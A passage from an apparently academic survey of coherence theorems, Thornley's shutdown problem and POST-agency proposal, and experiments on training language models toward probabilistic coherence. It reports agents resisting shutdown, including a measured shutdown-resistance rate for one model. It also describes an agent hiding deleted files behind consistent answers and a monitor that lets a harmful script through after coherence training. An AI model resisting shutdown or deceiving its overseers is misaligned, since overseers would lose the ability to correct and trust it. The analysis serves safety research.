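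The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, replied that no theorem supports this argument. The theorem it needs would show that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than some alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley went through the theorems that people cite:

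| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem | An agent maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences obey four axioms | Any link to dominated strategies |
| Savage's theorem | Much the same, but with credences derived from choices | Any link to dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent with incoherent credences can be led into a sure loss | Any limit on preferences |
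| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids being dominated only if it maximises expected utility for some credences | Agents with incomplete or cyclic preferences |

The four axioms in the first row are completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Transitivity rules out the circular preferences among hosting firms. Independence requires the preference between two options to stay the same when both are mixed with the same third option. Continuity rules out values so important that no chance of anything else can outweigh them, so ranking safety strictly above the task would violate it.

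Completeness requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Suppose the agent has no preference between a faster server and a more private one. If it were indifferent, a $1 discount on the faster server would make it prefer that server. If it still has no preference after the discount, it has a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

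A trader can try to exploit the gap. The agent starts with the discounted fast server, swaps it for the private one, and then swaps that for the fast server at full price, losing $1. But its preferences don't force it to make either swap, and it can protect itself by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up the discounted server, it would refuse the full-price one and keep the private one. Thornley proves that this policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

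Critics objected that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem is too narrow, since the cited results do connect avoiding certain losses with some kinds of consistency. This is partly a dispute about words. A more substantial objection is that an agent with this policy will come to *act* as if its preferences were complete. Once it has refused the full-price server in favour of the private one, it will keep refusing the full-price server. A safety proposal that relies on preferential gaps would have to ensure that the agent's past choices don't close those gaps.

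Agents could also face pressure to become coherent even if no theorem requires it. Rohin Shah argued that coherence by itself predicts little, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. The agent that circles among hosting firms might just value switching. Grace (2021) replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence arguments do give a reason to expect AI systems to pursue goals consistently. An agent that notices it has paid $3 for nothing has a reason to change. But a million options form about 500 billion pairs, and checking them all would cost far more than most traders could extract. The pressure is therefore strongest against contradictions that are easy to find and lose the agent a lot of money, and Thornley's policy removes most of the pressure to eliminate preferential gaps.

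### Why a coherent agent might resist shutdown

Incomplete preferences could be useful because of what complete ones imply. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. The first theorem is that if the agent prefers what it expects when the button stays unpressed, it will try to prevent a press, and if it prefers what it expects after a press, it will try to cause one. The theorem has six conditions:

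- The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It plans by predicting what it would do at the next step.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button.
- It doesn't care how probability is divided among outcomes it is indifferent between.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers.

The theorem also requires coherent credences, because Thornley represents the agent's beliefs about each action's results as a probability distribution. If an agent concludes from one calculation that tampering makes a press less likely, and from another that it makes one more likely, the last condition doesn't determine what the agent will do.

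This result would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but a second theorem shows that such agents are rare if their preferences are complete. Suppose an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts, in either a short life or a long one, and always prefers more facts to fewer within lives of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between a short life with 3 facts and a long one with 2, then it must prefer a long life with 3 facts to that short life. For each short life, the agent can therefore be indifferent to at most one long life, so it has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs. In most situations it will then have a reason to influence the button. A third theorem shows that even a slightly patient agent will sometimes accept less of what it wants now to influence the button later.

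The second theorem assumes completeness when it treats a lack of preference as indifference. If the agent has a preferential gap instead, adding a fact to the long life needn't create a preference, so the agent can lack a preference in all 36 pairs.

### An agent that ignores how long it will run

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length. In this proposal, an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Developers would reward the agent less for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length, and would prevent it from remembering which lengths it chose before. This training has worked in simple agents.

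The agent must also be unwilling to pay to shift probability between options when it has no preference among them, much as someone who likes every flavour on a prize wheel equally wouldn't bribe the operator. Thornley proves that such an agent never pays to change how long it is likely to run. In one example, an agent cares only about making paperclips, and resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip:

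| Choice | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

In this example, an expected-utility maximiser resists shutdown, but Thornley's agent allows it. The agent compares the options separately for each possible length of time before shutdown, and allowing shutdown is better whether it comes early or late. When neither option is better at every length, an agent following a stronger version of the rule adds up the expected utilities across lengths, ignoring how likely each length is. Here the totals are 4 for allowing shutdown and 2 for resisting it. The stronger rule lets the agent make long-term investments.

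Contradictory credences about when shutdown will come can't change this decision. The agent could estimate the chance of an early shutdown at 90% by one method and 40% by another, and the totals would still be 4 and 2. But its beliefs must still meet two other requirements.

One requirement is that every action leave some chance of every trajectory length. If the agent were certain that resisting would rule out an early shutdown, it might treat the choice as one between different lengths and choose at random. Thornley argues that competent agents won't be so certain, because a Bayesian can never raise a credence of zero. This argument assumes Bayesian updating, which Thornley supports with Dutch book arguments. Yet a capable model can wrongly rule out a possibility, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did with two of the proteins.

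The agent also has to estimate what it would achieve *given* each length. If a contradiction led it to expect 5 paperclips instead of 2 from resisting and being shut down late, it would favour resisting, by 5 to 4. Such estimates may concern very unlikely events. A critic in the discussion of *The shutdown problem: incomplete preferences as a solution* objected that the agent must take absurd conditions seriously, such as people leaving it on after egregiously bad behaviour.

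Conditional probabilities of this kind are sensitive to small errors. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.1% chance that it will keep running after a theft, and a 0.05% chance that it will keep running and also make a large profit. The chance of the profit, given that it keeps running, is then 50%. If the second figure were 0.07%, the chance would be 70%, so an error of 0.02 percentage points shifts the conditional probability by 20 points. Even the most coherent model in Andrews and Sarkar's stock-market tests was 0.2 points from coherence on average.

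A coherent agent can also resist. Thornley describes one that would see surviving after it resisted as evidence that it is powerful, so it expects 10 paperclips if it resists and survives. Thornley replies that surviving after barely resisting would be even stronger evidence, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting and would rarely succeed.

Ignoring the chance of shutdown also makes the agent reckless. Suppose it can earn a user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn another $100 if it stays on. It has a 99% chance of staying on if it works and a 1% chance if it steals. Working is worth $100 on average and stealing $3, but the agent steals because stealing earns $1 more whether or not it is shut down. Thornley answers that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it, but this helps only if they can repair the damage, and shutting down a server agent does not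 restore a database it has deleted.

### Is the price too high?

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the danger may be smaller than Thornley's theorems suggest and that the proposed solution has serious drawbacks. The theorems describe an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. Thorstad compares this agent to a dog that wants to eat something foul off the ground but drops it when told to. A request to stop is evidence that continuing will do harm, so an agent that cares about people's wishes will object to tampering with the shutdown button after such a request, even if it didn't before.

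This reply resembles the reasoning behind the off-switch game, so it again assumes coherence. An agent that treats the request to stop as evidence will stop only if the request raises its estimate of harm enough. Language models often update too little, and Carey's robot with the sign error dismissed the order as a mistake. An agent that values obedience for its own sake would depend less on updating, but developers would have to instil that value.

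To show how much an agent can lose by having no preference about how long a game lasts, Thorstad uses a simulated game of the kind that Carissa Cullen and others used to train such agents in 2026. An agent collects coins for two steps but can press a button to play for three more. An ordinary agent presses it and collects more coins. The agent with no preference picks a short or a long game at random, however many coins the long one offers, so its losses have no upper limit. Cullen and colleagues' agents scored close to the maximum for usefulness, but this score compares each agent only with the best possible play in a game of the same length.

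How much this matters depends on what counts as shutdown. Thornley defines it as receiving a particular signal. Being hit by a car doesn't count, so a rubbish-collecting robot would still wait for a gap in traffic. The agent gives up value only when it could benefit by changing when the signal comes, and in those cases a company may want people to decide the timing anyway.

### How consistent are models' preferences?

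Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to choose between two outcomes at a time. The researchers asked repeatedly, swapped the order of the options and combined the answers into a probability of choosing each one. They then fitted a model in which each outcome's utility varies around an average:

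P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² measures how much its utility varies, and Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The better this formula fits, the closer the preferences are to a single scale. It fitted larger models better, and they also chose more decisively. The share of sets of three outcomes that formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% for the largest, compared with 25% for random choices.

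That is a large improvement, but 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million sets of three. A rate just under 1% would therefore leave about 200,000 cycles, and a trader needs only one to exploit the agent.

The design also favours consistency. The models had to answer "A" or "B", so they couldn't say they had no preference, and combining answers across both orders of the options hides some effects of presentation. The test also relies on stated preferences, which may not match what a model does as an agent. Other studies have found less consistency. Andrews reports that Tak and others (2026) found widespread violations of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, though fewer when models reasoned for longer. He also reports that Chadwick and others (2025) showed how to exploit models' cyclic preferences with money pumps. In a study by Wen (2025), giving a model a role such as "economist" made its purchases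 much less consistent.

If larger models do become more decisive, Thornley's proposal has to work against that trend, because it needs agents that choose at random between lives of different lengths.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied consistency in models' mistakes. An agent that deletes the same wrong folder in every run has a bias, while one that deletes a different folder each time shows variance. The researchers split errors accordingly:

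error = bias² + variance

Researchers measured how much of the models' error came from variance across attempts, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models answered science and safety questions, among other tasks, and some also fixed software. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Longer attempts at the same question also had a larger share than shorter ones, with similar accuracy, so the pattern wasn't only due to harder questions taking longer.

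As Qwen3 model size increased, the variance share fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

This is weaker evidence about goals than it may seem. The study measured the share of error that is variance, which can rise while both kinds of error fall. If a model's error drops from 0.40, half of it variance, to 0.10, four fifths of it variance, then variance has fallen from 0.20 to 0.08. Most of the tasks also had known right answers, and a model can make random mistakes while pursuing a stable goal. The two studies are therefore compatible. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over many answers, which removes much of the variance that Hägele and colleagues measured. An agent acts on one answer at a time, so that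 variance can still affect what it does.

Random failures can still be dangerous. Thorstad reports that in Schlatter and others' shutdown experiment, Grok 4 resisted 2% of the time even when told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. If an agent resisted 2% of shutdowns at random, it would have a 64% chance of resisting at least once in 50 shutdowns.

### People are inconsistent too

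An agent that infers people's preferences from their behavior has to allow for their contradictions. Suppose an engineer always says that scripts should be tested but usually runs them untested. Her actions don't show whether she values speed and says what her manager wants to hear, or values testing and gives in to impatience.

In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that this problem is general. They described a person by a reward function, which represents her values, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour. Any behaviour fits many such pairs. She might be perfectly rational and want exactly what she does, or perfectly anti-rational and want the opposite. More observations can't separate these explanations, because both fit everything she does. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because these extreme ones are about as simple as any. Designers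 therefore have to add assumptions about how people make mistakes, such as the off-switch game's assumption that the human is approximately rational.

### The theorems that predict danger

Incoherent preferences weaken both the proofs of safety and the arguments for expecting agents to resist shutdown. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers a trained agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or move to a state that it can keep revisiting. Suppose a reward function makes shutdown the best choice. If we swap its rewards for shutdown and the other state, a sufficiently patient agent does better by staying on. If there are nine such states and all these reward functions are equally likely, at most one in ten favours shutdown.

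Thorstad rejects the assumption that they are equally likely, because training also shapes what an agent does in situations it hasn't met. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and others. It argues that what happens under most rearrangements of an agent's values reveals little about how that agent will behave.

The proof also assumes that the agent chooses the best policy for a single reward function. If the agent's preferences are circular, it has no best policy. If it values staying on at 10 by one calculation and shutting down at 11 by another, it may shut down even though its reward function favours staying on. A developer therefore can't cite incoherence to dismiss a theorem that predicts danger and then rely on a safety proof that also assumes coherence. But when neither proof applies, it doesn't follow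 that danger and safety are equally likely, and only evidence about the particular agent can show which to expect.

Some results about shutdown don't assume coherent preferences. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) examines whether an agent that accepts shutdown in one setting will also accept it in a similar one. One of its theorems covers agents that are nearly optimal for a known reward. Another treats a language model as a fixed rule that turns its input into probabilities for the next piece of text. It limits how fast the chance of not shutting down can grow as the inputs move away from those in the original setting. This theorem doesn't refer to the model's reward, credences or preferences, so contradictions among them can't invalidate it. To use it, a company would have to show that its agent shuts down reliably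 in tests and measure how much the agent's real inputs differ from the test inputs.

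## Can models be trained to be coherent, and would that make them safer?

Most of the safety proofs covered so far assume that at least one party is coherent, though some don't refer to an agent's beliefs at all. Developers could try to make models more coherent instead of changing the proofs, either by correcting a model's answers afterwards or by training it to give more coherent ones.

### Correcting a set of forecasts

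The calculation that finds a Dutch book can also show how to remove it. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) treats a model's probabilities as market prices and finds the corrected prices that would guarantee a trader the largest profit against the originals. If a model gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%, the corrected figures are about 45% and 55%. The paper's system takes a question, generates logically related ones, asks the model about each, and returns the corrected answer to the original.

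One round of correction doesn't make the answers coherent, because each question has its own set of related questions. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 50%, 60% and 70% for three successive rewordings of a question. The system corrects the first answer using the second, and the second using the third, so it returns about 55% and 65%, which still differ. Repeating the correction can bring the answers closer together.

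Paleka and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o mini with questions based on news articles. The table shows the results after four rounds, each time using a single law of probability. A set of answers failed a test if it was at least about as contradictory as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance.

| | No correction | Corrected for opposites | Corrected for rewordings | Corrected for total probability |
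|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tests of opposites | 43% | 9% | 44% | 53% |
| Failed tests of rewordings | 27% | 17% | 3% | 18% |
| Failed tests of "A and B" | 20% | 65% | 12% | 5% |
| Average contradiction, all ten laws | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.173 |

Correcting for opposites removed most of the contradictions between opposites, but it created so many others that the overall average rose by half. It also made the forecasts less accurate. Correcting for the law of total probability reduced the average contradiction for all ten laws. But Paleka and colleagues found no reliable improvement in accuracy or in laws the correction didn't target.

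Using all ten laws at once would take 49 model calls per question. Four rounds would take 49⁴ calls, or almost six million, and cost about $2,500 per question even with this cheap model. A guardrail that checks 100 scripts a day couldn't work this way.

### Learning from a Bayesian's guesses

Training takes more computation at the start, but each later answer can then take little. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained models to imitate a program that updates exactly by Bayes' rule. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and then learns which one the user wanted. The assistant must infer from these choices how much the user cares about price, duration, number of stops and departure time.

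The Bayesian program chose correctly 81% of the time after five rounds. Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model, scored 37%, barely better than chance, and did no better after five rounds than after one. The researchers then trained one copy of it on the users' actual choices and another on the Bayesian program's recommendations, including the wrong ones. They also tested both copies on tasks outside the training.

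| Final accuracy of Gemma 2 9B | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

Training on the Bayesian guesses worked better than training on the correct answers, and the same was true for Llama and Qwen models. This is probably because nobody could infer the correct answer in the early rounds, when the assistant knows almost nothing about the user. The Bayesian guess shows what the evidence supports at that point.

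The skill carried over to hotels and shopping, but all three tasks involve inferring a person's tastes from their choices. Success on them is little evidence that the model would update properly on a warning in a server log. Qiu and colleagues measured recommendations, so a model could do well on their tests and still give contradictory probabilities.

The models might have learned to copy the Bayesian program's recommendations without forming its beliefs. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined this in the same models using probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. Probes could recover an approximation of the Bayesian program's beliefs about the user from the middle layers of Gemma, and were more accurate in the copy trained on Bayesian guesses.

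A belief that a probe can find may still have no effect on what the model does. To test this, the researchers altered the model's internal state by mixing in the typical state for a user with a particular preference, such as a strong preference for low prices. They checked whether the recommendation changed when the new belief implied a change and stayed the same when it didn't. Averaged over these two kinds of case, the copy trained on guesses responded correctly 77% of the time, while the copy trained on correct answers did so 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

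They also put the beliefs found by the probes into the exact formula for the best recommendation. For the copy trained on guesses, the formula's recommendations matched the Bayesian program's choice 86% of the time, compared with 84% for the model's own. This copy was therefore already making nearly full use of the beliefs that the probes could find. For the other copy, the formula's recommendations matched 78% of the time and the model's own 69%.

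This is the best evidence here that training can change an agent's decisions as well as the numbers it states, but the effect was partial. Changing the model's state at a single point did nothing, so the researchers had to change it across eight layers and dozens of tokens at once.

### Penalising contradictions

Few real problems have an exact Bayesian solution for a model to imitate, so another approach is to penalise contradictions directly. Learning to predict text doesn't remove them, because the people who wrote the text disagree. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proves this with a simple case. Suppose equal numbers of formal and informal documents discuss a backup program, and 80% of the formal ones say it is reliable while 80% of the informal ones deny it. A model that predicts this text perfectly gives the claim a probability of 80% in a formal context and 20%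 in an informal one. If the model trades at those probabilities, a bettor can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the program is reliable for 20 cents in the informal context and sell it back for 80 cents in the formal one. More text of the same kind wouldn't help, since the model already predicts it perfectly.

Researchers have tried several training signals that compare a model's answers with one another. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, found that small models trained on artificial texts gradually became more coherent when trained further on texts they had generated.

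*From Drift to Coherence* tries to reduce the drift in a model's beliefs as it answers the same question repeatedly. On a common-sense question, Llama 3.1 8B's average probabilities shifted during roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting five independently generated answers in the prompt removed most of this early drift. Further training with a penalty for drift also reduced it, without making the model less accurate. But a model that assigns 90% probability to a wrong option every time doesn't drift, so this stability is a weak safeguard.

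Andrews proposes penalizing a model by the profit from the best Dutch book against it, while a second model searches for questions on which the first contradicts itself. Andrews and Sarkar suggest rewarding a model for its answers to a whole set of related questions. Neither paper reports a training experiment.

Dragonevskiy did train models this way, using a few simple kinds of Dutch book. The main experiments used a version of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, which judged statements in two formats, one in Russian and one in English. If p₁ and p₂ are the model's credences in the two formats, the penalties were

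|p(A) + p(not A) − 1| / 2 within each format, and |p₁(A) − p₂(A)| / 2 between them.

In the first experiment, the model was trained on facts and these penalties together. Contradictions between opposite statements nearly vanished, but in two of the four runs the model's credences also stopped tracking the truth, and its accuracy on simple reasoning questions fell to chance. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse: some models gave every statement a credence of about 50%, while others gave extreme credences that agreed with one another but not with the facts.

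The second experiment added a penalty for inaccurate credences in statements whose truth was known. The table compares ten runs that used all the penalties with ten that trained only on facts.

| | Facts only | Facts and penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction between opposites (median) | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Contradiction between formats (mean) | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Contradiction in chains of comparisons (mean) | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
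| Accuracy on new facts | 83.2% | 84.8% |

The model became far more coherent with no loss of accuracy, although one run still clearly degraded. The improvement extended to chains of comparisons, such as "A is higher than B, and B is higher than C", which the penalties didn't cover. But in the first experiment, contradictions involving "and" were about as large as before any training.

The penalties also worked on a second model, Phi-3.5. When Dragonevskiy tested it with a new way of phrasing "not", the contradiction between opposites was 0.0052, compared with 0.126 without the penalties. The lower figure was still several hundred times the one for the phrasing used in training. With a larger Qwen model, one of four runs collapsed to 51% accuracy on facts. Small changes to the settings seemed to prevent this.

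The mean contradiction of 0.041 between formats corresponds to a gap of about eight percentage points. A gap that size in the probability that a script does damage would still be far too large for a guardrail with a 1% limit. Dragonevskiy measured the model's answers and didn't test whether an agent would act on these credences.

Training for accuracy can also reduce contradictions. Andrews reports that Chandak and others (2025) rewarded models for good forecasts and found fewer contradictions on Paleka and colleagues' tests, although the training didn't target them. The effect depends on the kind of training, since Dragonevskiy's facts-only runs made contradictions between opposites slightly worse.

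### When coherence makes a monitor worse

Any coherent set of answers, right or wrong, avoids a penalty for contradictions. Suppose a monitor, asked two questions about a script, gives it a 1.6% chance of doing damage and a 99.8% chance of being harmless. These add up to 101.4%, and the smallest change that makes them coherent lowers each by 0.7 points, to 0.9% and 99.1%. If 1.6% was correct, the change makes that answer less accurate, and a guardrail with a 1% limit that would have blocked the script now lets it run.

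This is consistent with the theorem that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is always more accurate. The total squared error of the two answers falls slightly, whether or not the script does damage. But the guardrail uses only the first answer, which has become worse.

Penalizing a monitor for inaccuracy can prevent such mistakes only where somebody knows the truth. Engineers have plenty of examples of scripts that wasted disk space, but perhaps none of scripts that destroyed a database and its backup together. Training could therefore remove contradictions in the monitor's judgments about both kinds of harm while correcting its errors only about wasted disk space, and the monitor would then look equally reliable on both.

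For an agent, the effect also depends on its aims. The robot valued acting immediately at 7 hours by one method and 4.4 by another. If training lowered the first figure to 4.4, the robot would stop bypassing the engineer. But that robot wanted to help her, and an agent that wants to keep running no matter what would use more coherent beliefs to plan its escape better. Andrews recommends the penalties only as a complement to other training signals, and Paleka and colleagues say developers should first weigh the benefits and harms to safety.

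### Contradictions as evidence for overseers

Contradictions also help people check AI systems. In 2023, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed looking for them in tasks where nobody can judge the answers. For example, a chess engine stronger than any human should give a position and its left-right mirror image the same value, provided that castling is no longer possible. If the two values differ, at least one must be wrong, so an overseer can detect the error without knowing which value is wrong.

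Paleka and colleagues extended this idea to forecasts and built 3,000 tests from questions about events up to 2028. On questions from prediction markets, the correlation between models' contradictions and their forecasting errors was 0.92 for the rule that P(A) × P(B | A) must equal P(A and B), but only 0.14 for a rule about "or". Some of the correlation arises because stronger models both contradict themselves less and forecast better.

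Training against contradictions could break this link between consistency and accuracy. When Paleka and colleagues corrected GPT-4o mini's forecasts for contradictions between an event and its opposite, those contradictions fell by almost 90%, but the forecasts became less accurate. An overseer who relied on a test for such contradictions would have concluded that the model had improved. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to do well on consistency tests without becoming more accurate, and suggest having an adversary choose the tests.

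Overseers could also keep some tests out of training. But Dragonevskiy's penalties removed contradictions in chains of comparisons without targeting them, so training can also change results on held-out tests. That is an improvement if the underlying errors are gone, but if they remain, overseers have lost a warning sign.

The risk is greatest when a model deceives deliberately. Suppose the server agent has deleted customer files and reports that it hasn't. An engineer can ask separately about disk space, the log and the last backup, and look for answers that contradict each other. Penalizing contradictions would train the agent to give consistent answers, whether or not they are true.

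Overseers might instead look for beliefs inside the model. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to do this without knowing any correct answers. They put each question to a model twice, once with "yes" as the answer and once with "no", and recorded the model's internal activity. They then trained a probe to turn this activity into a probability that each answer was true, by minimising

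[p(yes) + p(no) − 1]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}².

The first term is zero only if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving 50% to everything. Burns and colleagues hoped that truth would be one of the few features of a model's internal activity to meet these conditions.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that many other features meet them too. A probe can track any property of a question, such as whether it mentions a backup, by outputting 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" when the question has that property, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms are then zero for every question, although the probe's output doesn't depend on which answer is true. In some experiments, the researchers added a character's opinion to each text, and the probes often tracked that opinion instead of the correct answer.

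Tsvilodub and colleagues avoided this problem because they could calculate the correct Bayesian beliefs and train their probes to match them. An overseer has no such target for questions that nobody can answer. Requiring a probe to obey more laws of probability would rule out some wrong features, but a feature that represents the opinions of a coherent, mistaken person would satisfy all of them.
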